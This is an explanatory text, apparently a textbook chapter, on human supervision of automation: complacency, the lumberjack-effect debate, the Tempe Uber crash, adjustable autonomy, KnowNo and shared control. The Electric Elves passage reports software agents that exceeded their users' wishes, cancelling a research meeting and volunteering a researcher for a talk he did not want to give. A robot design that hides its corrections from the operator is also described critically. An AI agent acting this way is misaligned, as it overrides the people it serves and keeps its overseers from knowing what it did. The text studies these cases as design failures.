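A supervisor can miss a machine's error either by not looking or by looking and believing the machine. The first is complacency, in which people monitor the automation too little, usually because it has been reliable. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If the firefighter is talking on the radio while the robot drives past a child, she may have become complacent. If she looks at a picture of a small shape under a blanket, reads the robot's label "no person" and moves on, she is showing automation bias. An alarm that draws her eyes to the screen would help with complacency, but not with automation bias if it came with the same wrong label.

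The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the research on complacency in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers had found evidence of it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is lower in simple tasks. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the automation can make the supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain.

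Checking less often can be reasonable. Suppose the robot mislabels one room in a thousand. A firefighter who checks every picture will confirm 999 correct labels for every error she finds, probably while a crew waits for an answer. But if she skips some pictures, she has no way of knowing whether the mislabelled room is among them.

People seem to stay more alert when they keep an important decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, partial automation and full automation in a piloting experiment. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, but the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. Pilots had significantly more tracking error under manual control than under either kind of automation, but they responded faster in the monitoring task under partial automation than under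 full automation. Response speed is only indirect evidence of how often a supervisor would miss a failure altogether.

Telling supervisors to check everything can also make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a study that Ephrath reported in 1980, in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse. The operators did not show automation bias. They went on making the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

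### What happens when the automation fails

To measure these effects, experimenters let people work with automation for a while, make it fail, and see how well they carry on by hand. Endsley and Kiris (1995) found that intermediate levels of automation best preserved both situation awareness and performance after a failure. Some other experiments found that more automation made recovery worse and others found no such effect, but most had too little statistical power to settle the question.

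In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues therefore pooled 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted the degree of automation as higher if the machine did more at one of the four stages in the model by Parasuraman and colleagues, or if it also took on later stages. They then used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau to measure how closely each outcome followed the degree of automation. Tau is +1 if the outcome always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

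As automation increased, routine performance improved (average tau of +0.51), but performance after a failure got worse (−0.34), as did situation awareness (−0.29). Workload also fell, though more weakly (−0.24). Researchers call the trade-off between routine work and failures the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the further it falls.

The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action. Of the two hypothetical robots compared earlier, the scout mostly helps with analysis, because the firefighter decides where it goes, while the planner is heavily involved in selecting actions.

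Wickens, who worked on the meta-analysis, suggests in his part of Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, that poor recovery may come from complacency together with the loss of the "generation effect", the tendency to remember actions better when you came up with them yourself. A firefighter who decided to search the second floor first will probably remember why, but if the planner set the order, she may not know which rooms it left for later, or even that it left any.

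Whether the extra automation is worth having depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. If it saves two minutes on every routine search but each failure adds 50 minutes, then one failure in 100 searches means 198 minutes saved and 50 lost, while ten failures mean 180 saved and 500 lost. Failures may take longer to handle as they become rarer, because the supervisor will be less prepared for each one. If a failure leads to someone's death, saving minutes on the other searches does little to make up for it.

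### The dispute over professional operators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that these results do not carry over to complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments included non-students. They present the results of those four alongside results from their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator. The table gives the tau values for each group, with the pooled averages in the first row. A dash means there is no value.

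| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after failure | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 experiments, average | +0.51 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Military personnel, outside their expertise | −0.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic tasks | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | – | – | – |
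| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

The experiments with non-students show no consistent benefit or cost. The nuclear operators' situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction in a full-scope simulator with expert operators doing realistic control tasks, and did not find the trade-off.

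Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation. The table partly supports the objection in their title. Among the non-students, only the air traffic controllers have a value for performance after a failure, the outcome that matters most for knowing whether a supervisor can still take control, so the other studies of non-students leave that half of the prediction untested.

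Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to Kaber. By their account, he agreed that individual experiments had given inconsistent results and that researchers should study more realistic work. But he wanted to refine the levels of automation because they are "handy" and are the best that human factors researchers can offer designers. He thought that abandoning them without a replacement would discard something valuable along with the flaws. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the approach is already 65 years old.

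They also question whether the levels are useful. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines started with rigid definitions of levels but dropped them after some experience, because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that do not fit a single scale. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes. Kaber could point to the car industry, which had recently adopted levels. His argument gives designers a reason to keep the levels until something better comes along, but it does not show that more automation makes professionals worse at handling failures.

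Several factors may explain the conflicting results. Students who learned a task a few hours earlier have little knowledge to fall back on when the automation fails, whereas licensed operators know the plant well. When automation carries out a procedure, an expert may have more time to look at the rest of the plant, which could explain the nuclear operators' better awareness. Crews in a simulator probably also expect something to go wrong, so the exercise does not reproduce a quiet night shift after months without a fault. And because the ranking method relies on statistical significance, a 0 in the table may only mean the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

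The meta-analysis is therefore fairly good evidence about people with little experience doing short laboratory tasks. It remains uncertain how much professionals' performance suffers when automation fails. Bainbridge's prediction is even harder to test because it concerns skills that fade over years.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. She formally had full authority over the car and could take control at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating.

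The investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and a camera that faced the operator.

| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Does not yet detect the pedestrian | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
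| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

Uber's self-driving car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had detected the woman early enough but failed to identify that she was crossing. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, and its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to recognise the danger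 and act during that second, but the system did not alert the operator.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. The account on her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds.

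The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Her distraction broke the rules, but the automation had also removed the immediate penalty for not watching. A driver steering by hand could hardly look down for 26.5 seconds without leaving the lane. She had completed that route 73 times with the system in control. She could still respond to a warning, and about 19 minutes before the crash she took control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging, but the warning before the impact came only a fifth of a second ahead of it.

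Uber had also removed protections that did not depend on one person's attention. The Volvo came with emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which allowed it to run more cars.

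Other operators used their phones too. Supervisors checked the camera recordings infrequently, but still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Half of them received more training and the other half lost their jobs. The company treated these as individual lapses, while the NTSB concluded that people in general are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If so, a designer should expect some operators not to be looking when the automation fails, whether or not it is fair to blame them.

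### Helping supervisors to stay ready

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera that alerted the driver after several seconds of looking away. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, kept Volvo's braking system on and stopped suppressing its own emergency braking. The braking changes are probably the most dependable, because they work even if nobody in the car is paying attention. Two operators can both become complacent, and the camera can't detect whether a driver understands what they are looking at.

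The Tempe case shows how badly supervision can fail, but it does not show how most drivers behave. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers supervising partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that drivers' workload was suboptimal, while others found it similar to that of manual driving. Some also found a marked increase in glances away from the road, but others did not.

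Evidence on people supervising robots is thinner. In the 2025 blending experiment by Mol and colleagues, participants ended up with more unwanted grinding when they supervised the robot arm than when they worked by hand, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trials were far too short to test whether attention fades over half an hour, but the result suggests that even a fresh supervisor with a stop button may not catch an error before it does damage.

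Better displays may help. Hancock and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which Kaber and others gave supervisors of a remote rover audio and visual cues about its changing automation. The cues improved performance and reduced the loss of situation awareness. Wickens also suggests training supervisors to understand the automation's logic and to "expect the unexpected". He cites his own 2010 work as evidence that the trade-off can be avoided. In that work, more automation did not necessarily make people worse at handling failures.

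Bainbridge recommends letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of, so she would teach general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. She also thinks the design should depend on how quickly things can go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, an automatic response has to deal with it. If no reliable response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process.

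A rescue robot can often wait in a corridor while the firefighter works out what has happened, but the supervisor of a car travelling at 44 miles per hour does not have that time. The robot still has to leave the building eventually, though, and the firefighter may have to drive it out. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. A fire service that buys a robot because the robot seldom needs help should therefore plan more driving practice than it gave with its old robot.

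## Passing control back and forth during a task

A person and a robot can change how they divide the work during a job. The firefighter may let the rescue robot drive itself down a clear corridor, take the joystick on a broken staircase and hand control back at the top. This is traded control, in which the person and the robot take turns, with only one controlling a task at a time. Adjustable autonomy is a broader term for any arrangement where the person, the robot or both change the robot's autonomy during operation. Some engineers call it variable or sliding autonomy.

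Each change of control follows a cycle. Something triggers the change, such as smoke covering the camera, and one of the parties must have the authority to make it. Control then passes from one party to the other, and the receiver must be ready to use it. Suppose the robot reaches the staircase, stops steering and returns control to the firefighter while she is talking on the radio. The robot has a sensible reason and the authority to return control, and the transfer works, but nobody is driving because the firefighter isn't ready.

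### Who can make the switch

Only the person can switch control in an adaptable system, only the machine can in an adaptive system, and either can in a mixed-initiative system. In *Human–Robot Interface for Embedding Sliding Adjustable Autonomy Methods*, Palar, Terres and de Oliveira (2020) take a version of this distinction from Hardin and Goodrich, who use "adjustable" only for systems that the person switches. Other researchers use the word for all three kinds.

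With an adaptable robot, the firefighter decides every change of control, but she has to notice when one is needed, often when she is busiest. An adaptive robot can respond while she is looking elsewhere, but it may also take over when she is about to act sensibly herself. With mixed initiative, either the firefighter or the robot can catch a problem and start a change, so the system needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

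Hardin and Goodrich compared the three approaches in a simulated search, with 200 robots looking for five people placed at random on a map. According to Palar and colleagues' summary, mixed initiative did better when a procedure imitated an operator's prior knowledge. This supports letting both sides switch control, but only mildly, because a procedure doesn't get tired or lose track of 200 robots as a human operator might.

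Palar and colleagues built an adaptive system for a robot that climbs gas storage tanks on magnetic wheels and inspects the welds. The system has four levels of autonomy, from manual driving to a mode in which the operator only sets the end point. The controller chooses a level using muscle signals from an armband the operator wears, the joystick movements and the position of the weld. It raises the robot's autonomy only when the operator's actions are endangering the task. The operator never selects a level, and the designers consider it an advantage that the system corrects mistakes while leaving the operator with the impression of control. That may make the work more pleasant, but an operator who doesn't know that the robot corrected her cannot learn from the mistake, and she may wrongly believe that she could do the job alone.

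Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* that even the most capable machine should not have final decision-making authority. A designer can build this rule into an adaptive system by letting the person overrule any transfer of control. The rule is less clear when the machine requests a decision and the person does not respond.

### Weighing a better decision against the wait

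Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, treat that problem mathematically. They wrote their transfer-of-control model for software agents that work in teams with people, but it applies equally well to a robot. It takes account of how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon each is likely to reply, what it costs to leave the decision unmade, and what it would cost to rearrange the team's plans to gain time. Without any rearranging, the expected value of asking a person and waiting for the answer is

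EU = ∫ P(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q(t) is the quality of a decision made then, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until then. For every possible reply time, the formula subtracts the loss from the quality and weights the result by how likely that reply time is. If the quality is constant and each second of waiting adds the same loss, the formula gives the quality minus the loss per second times the average wait.

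Suppose the robot reaches two doors and a crew is waiting to hear which one to use. The firefighter's decision is worth 10, because she knows the building. The robot's decision is worth 6 and takes no time. Each second of waiting subtracts 0.1 from the decision's value.

| Average wait for her reply | Cost of waiting | Value of asking | Value of deciding alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
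| 20 seconds | 2 | 8 | 6 | Ask |
| 40 seconds | 4 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 60 seconds | 6 | 4 | 6 | Decide alone |

The firefighter is the better judge in every row, but the robot should not always ask her. The value of asking also depends on how ready she is to decide. If she has lost track of where the robot is, her decision may be worth only 7, which makes asking worth 5 even with a 20-second wait.

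A robot can ask a person, wait for a fixed time and then decide for itself, but this compromise doesn't always help. If replies take 20 seconds on average, and the chance of a reply in the next second is the same however long the robot has waited, then after 30 seconds of silence the average remaining wait is still 20 seconds. The robot faces the same choice as at the start, so if it was right to ask, it is right to keep waiting. Scerri and colleagues show that a machine should plan to take back control only if, at some moment, the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own.

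That can happen when each extra second of waiting does more harm than the last, as when a fire spreads, or when the lack of a reply is informative. Say there is an 80% chance that the firefighter replies after exactly ten seconds and a 20% chance that the radio link is dead. Asking with a ten-second limit is then worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2, which is better than deciding at once. Waiting without a limit would be much worse, because a dead link never produces an answer.

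The model grew out of failures in Electric Elves, a system that ran for more than six months at a University of Southern California research institute. Each researcher had a software agent that could reschedule meetings, order lunch or volunteer its user to give a talk. At first, the agents learned from their users' answers when to ask and when to act alone. An agent that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely for a reply, while the user's colleagues waited in a meeting room, unsure whether he was coming.

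The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided by itself. Performance improved, but one agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the limit had passed. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

According to the model, a single time limit worked badly because users' reply times varied, as did the value of their decisions relative to the agent's. Users took about five minutes on average to reply at their desks, about an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to present at a research meeting. A five-minute limit does little harm when the agent's decision is nearly as good as the user's, but it does a great deal when the user's decision is worth ten times as much and the user is out of the office.

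An agent can also gain time by changing the team's plans, for instance by announcing that a meeting will start 15 minutes late. This is most useful when the user is moderately likely to reply, because a user about to answer doesn't need the extra time and an unreachable one won't use it. The rescue robot could send the waiting crew to search another floor. If that causes a loss of 1 but reduces the loss from waiting to 0.02 a second, asking is worth 7.8 even with an average wait of 60 seconds, and the firefighter still makes the decision.

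In the later version of Electric Elves, the agents planned whole sequences of such steps, and the researchers reported that the agents made many thousands of sensible choices about when to ask. Some users still wanted a say in those choices, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions. This is a useful compromise on authority because the machine chooses when to pass control within limits the person sets.

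The numbers are harder to get for a fire than for a meeting. A fire service could log how quickly its operators reply, but it would struggle to measure the value of a correct decision about a child's bedroom on the same scale as the harm of a second's delay. Designers also cannot assume that the person decides better. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, in which combinations of humans and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone.

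### Signals that a change is due

A machine that is allowed to change its own level of autonomy needs a basis for doing so, which could be the operator's mental state. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combines physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload, so that the system can offer help when the operator is struggling. Body sensors are a nuisance, though, and a designer would prefer signals that the robot already has.

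In *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation* (2021), Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues compared several such signals on a robotic wheelchair. Sixteen people without motor impairments drove it through courses with a doorway, a ramp, a narrow stretch, a tight turn and a moving obstacle, while watching for faulty gauges on a tablet. Depending on which of three autonomy levels was active, the wheelchair obeyed the joystick completely, blocked commands that would cause a collision, or averaged the person's commands with those of its own planner. The last level is shared control, since the person and the planner steer at the same time.

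Participants could ask aloud for more or less help, and an experimenter made the change. An automatic rule also raised the level of help when the wheelchair had been within 65 centimetres of an obstacle for more than three seconds, and lowered it after three seconds at more than 75 centimetres. If a participant's request conflicted with the rule, the request took priority. The level changed 1,044 times, about 11 times per trial. The researchers then trained programs to predict from the recorded signals whether the level would go up, go down or stay the same.

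| Signals available to the program | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (chance) | 45.9% |
| Smoothness and frequency of the person's joystick commands | 59.2% |
| Disagreement between the person's commands and the planner's | 85.4% |
| All of these, plus distance to the nearest obstacle | 91.9% |

Disagreement was by far the most useful single kind of signal. It is also easy to compute, because the wheelchair already has both sets of commands. However, the researchers had to design the comparison by hand. When they gave deep neural networks the raw commands instead, accuracy was only 58.6%.

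The result probably overstates somewhat how well the signals predict shifts in control. The data mix the participants' requests with shifts made by the automatic rule, which depended only on obstacles. The planner's job was to avoid obstacles, so its disagreement with the driver probably also rose near them, and the program may partly have been learning to predict the rule. The program learned when shifts happened, so the result does not show whether they helped.

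Shifts are also rare, with no change in 99.5% of the original data. If a detector were right 92% of the time, both when a shift occurred and when it didn't, then in 1,000 moments it would catch about five real shifts and raise about 80 false alarms. A wheelchair that changed its behaviour on every alarm would be very hard to drive. A designer could require the disagreement to last for a few seconds, but the wheelchair would then react later.

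### Robots that ask for help

Robots driven by language models often misread an instruction while appearing certain of it, which complicates the question of when to switch control. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method developed at Princeton and Google DeepMind that is the starting point for much of the recent work on this problem. In the paper's example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot should ask which bowl to use only if there is more than one.

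KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice test. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then picks an answer, and the program records the probability the model gave each option. These probabilities are unreliable, so KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one.

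To do this, the researchers collect example scenarios with known right answers, 400 in their experiments, and record the probability the model assigned to each right answer. They then set a threshold low enough that a target share of the right answers would have passed. In the basic version, with a target of 85%, they rank the 400 probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 341st as the threshold. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it shows them to a person and asks for a choice.

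Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the firefighter has told the robot to search the room by the stairs. The model gives 0.55 to the room on the left, 0.30 to the room on the right and less than 0.1 to every other option. Two options are above the threshold, so the robot asks the firefighter which one to search. If the model had given 0.9 to the room on the left, only that room would have been above the threshold, and the robot would have gone in without asking.

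The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, because a worse model leads to a lower threshold and more questions. For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by its weakest step, so the guarantee covers the whole job. They tested the method on a robot arm that sorted toy food on a tabletop and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The table compares the method with never asking and with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a set level.

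| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help was clearly useful, and KnowNo reached the same planning success as the simpler rule with fewer questions. It still needed help at least once in 92% of trials in the sorting test, but the experimenters had deliberately made the tasks ambiguous, so it might ask fewer questions in ordinary work.

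The kitchen robot also completed only 76% of its tasks against a target of 85%. Its plans met the target, but the robot could not always carry them out. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans, that the text given to the model describes the surroundings correctly, and that the person always answers faithfully. In the sorting test, the experimenters simulated the person's preferences, so they did not test whether a tired operator would choose the right option from the list or just pick the first one.

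The guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble the calibration examples. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls a version of this assumption less plausible when one action leads to another, although it credits KnowNo with tying uncertainty to an explicit rule for intervention. The guarantee is also an average over many situations. A robot calibrated on tidy offices could meet its 85% guarantee there and do much worse in a smoke-filled stairwell.

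Unlike the transfer-of-control model, KnowNo also doesn't account for the effects of waiting. A robot using it asks for help whenever more than one option remains, whether the person will reply in two seconds or two minutes. Scerri and colleagues had already criticised methods that hand over control whenever uncertainty is high, because they ignore how the delay affects everyone else. The delay hardly matters when a robot is clearing a table, but the rescue robot would need to calculate both whether it is unsure and whether it can wait for an answer.

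Later researchers have mostly tried to make robots ask fewer or more specific questions. A stricter guarantee leaves more options in the set, so a robot that must be right 95% of the time may ask constantly. To address this, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, retrain the language model with a penalty for letting another answer pass the threshold, which applies only once the right answer has passed it. In a simulated grid world, their robot asked for help less often than robots whose models had been retrained in other ways, with the same form of guarantee.

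Fewer questions save the operator work, but she may also lose track of what the robot is doing, because each question gives her that information. The help rate doesn't measure this loss. If the questions stop, she is again supervising a reliable machine, which is hard because she has to pay attention while nothing happens.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. The robot generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned model of its surroundings, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, with "none of the above" always included as a choice. Conformal prediction narrows the choices. If one movement remains, the robot performs it, and if several remain, it asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above"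 remains, the robot asks the person to take over and correct its movements, and it uses the corrections to improve.

A robot that has to put a block into one of two holes may need different kinds of help. If it doesn't know which hole the person means, a single word is enough, but if it knows the hole and keeps missing it, somebody has to guide the arm. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that accepted the checking model's confidence without question. The kind of help also affects how ready the person must be, because almost anyone can answer "left or right?" after a glance at the screen, while guiding the arm takes time and skill.

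### How long drivers take to resume control

All of these methods assume that the machine can wait for the person. A robot arm can stop above the table, but a car on a motorway keeps moving, so researchers have measured how long drivers take to resume control when an automated car prompts them to.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that earlier experiments had mostly used urgent situations and reported an average takeover time of about three seconds. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over in their own time when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had only been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading.

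At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 60 metres in 2 seconds and about 800 metres in 26. A system that gives every driver three seconds' notice because that is the average will give many of them too little time, and these will tend to be the least prepared. The drivers studied were not hurrying, so the slowest times measure how long some people take to feel ready when nobody rushes them, not how long they would need in an emergency.

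In *Take over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally drove worse. The time until a driver first touches the wheel is therefore an incomplete measure of a takeover, since she can have both hands on the wheel before she has looked in the mirror. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that takeovers were slower when drivers had been holding a device such as a phone, and faster when the request came as a sound or vibration or when the driver had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Most participants know that a request is coming, so real drivers may well be slower after months of uneventful trips.

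This is strong evidence against designs that rely on handing control to the driver in an emergency. In the Tempe crash, the alert came so late that no plausible improvement in training or displays would have helped. If a danger can develop faster than slower drivers can respond, the car has to brake or steer by itself, as Bainbridge recommended for any failure that develops within seconds.

Handing over control is still reasonable when the machine can predict the need, for example at a motorway exit. Even then, the car should keep driving until the driver shows she is ready, and it needs a safe way to stop if she never responds. The rescue robot should likewise hold its position on the staircase until the firefighter answers. If the floor beneath it is giving way, it should back away first and tell her afterwards.

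## Person and robot steering at the same time

In shared control, the person and the robot act on the same task at the same time. This avoids handovers, which can catch whoever takes over unprepared. On the broken staircase, the firefighter would keep her hand on the joystick throughout while the robot helped her steer straight.

Researchers often use "shared control" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the person has an important role. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses the term more narrowly, for a task that either the person or the automation could also do alone under the right conditions. This definition excludes a warning light, because the person still does all the steering, and the computer that keeps an unstable military aircraft in the air, because no pilot could do that by hand.

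### Two ways to combine commands

In haptic shared control, the person and the machine push on the same control. A motor in the joystick could push it to the right when the robot detects a hole on the left. The firefighter feels the push and can give way or resist, and the robot goes where the stick ends up pointing. Lane-keeping assistance in some cars is a simple version, turning the steering wheel gently while the driver holds it. Supporters compare haptic shared control to riding a horse, because horse and rider learn each other's intentions through touch.

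In blended shared control, the person and the machine don't touch the same control. Software takes a command from each and mixes them:

u = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_robot

Here u is the command the motors receive, and α is the robot's share of that command, between 0 and 1. If the firefighter steers 10 degrees left, the robot's planner computes 20 degrees left and α is 0.3, the robot turns 13 degrees left. She doesn't feel the planner's contribution and can only notice it in the camera image.

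Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, divide blending into two problems. The robot has to predict the person's goal, and it has to arbitrate, which means setting α. Their approach to prediction comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer people's goals from their actions by assuming people act fairly efficiently. In the usual version, the probability of a goal falls exponentially with the effort the person would have wasted if that were the goal.

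Suppose the firefighter is driving the robot towards two doorways. Her movements so far waste 1 unit of effort if she wants the left one and 3 units if she wants the right one. The weights are e⁻¹ = 0.37 and e⁻³ = 0.05, so if both doorways were equally likely at the start, the probability of the left one is now 0.37 ÷ 0.42, or about 88%. The robot works out how it would drive to the left doorway by itself, mixes that command with hers, and repeats the calculation when she next moves the stick.

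To set α, Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments used a measure of confidence based on distance:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

The distance to the nearest target is d, and D is the distance beyond which the robot has no confidence. If D is 4 metres and α equals the confidence, the robot contributes nothing at 5 metres, a quarter of the command at 3 metres and three quarters at 1 metre. The rule is simple, but it measures how near the robot is to a target, not how sure it is of the goal. With two doorways side by side, the robot would take most of the control at 1 metre even if it had picked the wrong one. Its help also brings it closer, which increases its share further. A designer could instead use the difference between the highest and lowest goal probabilities, which in the example is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

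Dragan and Srinivasa also ran a user study on what makes good arbitration. They concluded that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. If they are right, no single formula for α will suit both a recruit and a firefighter who has driven robots for years.

### How blending can cause a collision

Suppose a fallen beam blocks the middle of a corridor, with room to pass on both sides. The firefighter steers left (+1) and the robot's planner steers right (−1). Either command alone would avoid the beam. Combining them with equal weights gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the robot drives straight into the beam.

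The problem can also occur with unequal weights. If α is 0.4, the result is +0.2, a slight left turn, and the robot may still hit the beam. If α is 0.9, the result is −0.8 and the robot probably gets past on the right, but only by overruling the firefighter. Averaging works when the firefighter and the robot steer toward the same side and differ only in how sharply they turn. If they steer toward opposite sides, one command has to override the other.

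This conflict also occurs with haptic control, where two equal and opposite pushes leave the stick in the middle. But the firefighter would feel the resistance at once and could push harder or stop. With blending, the robot would go straight while she held the stick fully left, and she would not know why.

One remedy is to combine the person's goal with the robot's before the robot computes any steering. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* describes an intelligent wheelchair that blends human and robot input when choosing its next local destination, instead of blending motor commands. Its designers wanted it to respond better to the driver in cluttered places, where they say typical systems effectively remove human control at critical moments. This would help with the beam only if the system chose a destination on one side of it, because a point halfway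 between the person's destination and the robot's could lie on the beam.

*A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency* (2018) reports a validation study with 12 people and a user study with 14, in two environments that neither the operator nor the robot's software knew beforehand. The blended system could prevent collisions and improve the operator's performance without ever taking over completely. This would help a firefighter who might steer towards a gap the robot has already passed because her camera picture arrives late.

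### Acting when the goal is uncertain

A robot that predicts one goal and then helps with it can't do much until the prediction is fairly certain. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, keep all the possible goals in play. Their program gives each goal a probability and looks for the action with the lowest expected cost:

Q(a) = Σ P(g) × Q_g(a)

P(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g(a) is the total cost of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible for that goal. The table applies the formula to the two doorways, with invented costs.

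| Next move | Cost if she wants the left doorway | Cost if she wants the right doorway | Expected cost at 50% left | Expected cost at 88% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 6 | 6 | **6** | 6 |
| Turn left | 5 | 9 | 7 | **5.5** |
| Turn right | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8.5 |

When the doorways are equally likely, the robot drives straight on, which is useful for reaching either one. It turns left only once the left doorway is more than 75% likely. The full method also adds a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the robot's action and the person's command, so a correction five times as large carries 25 times the penalty.

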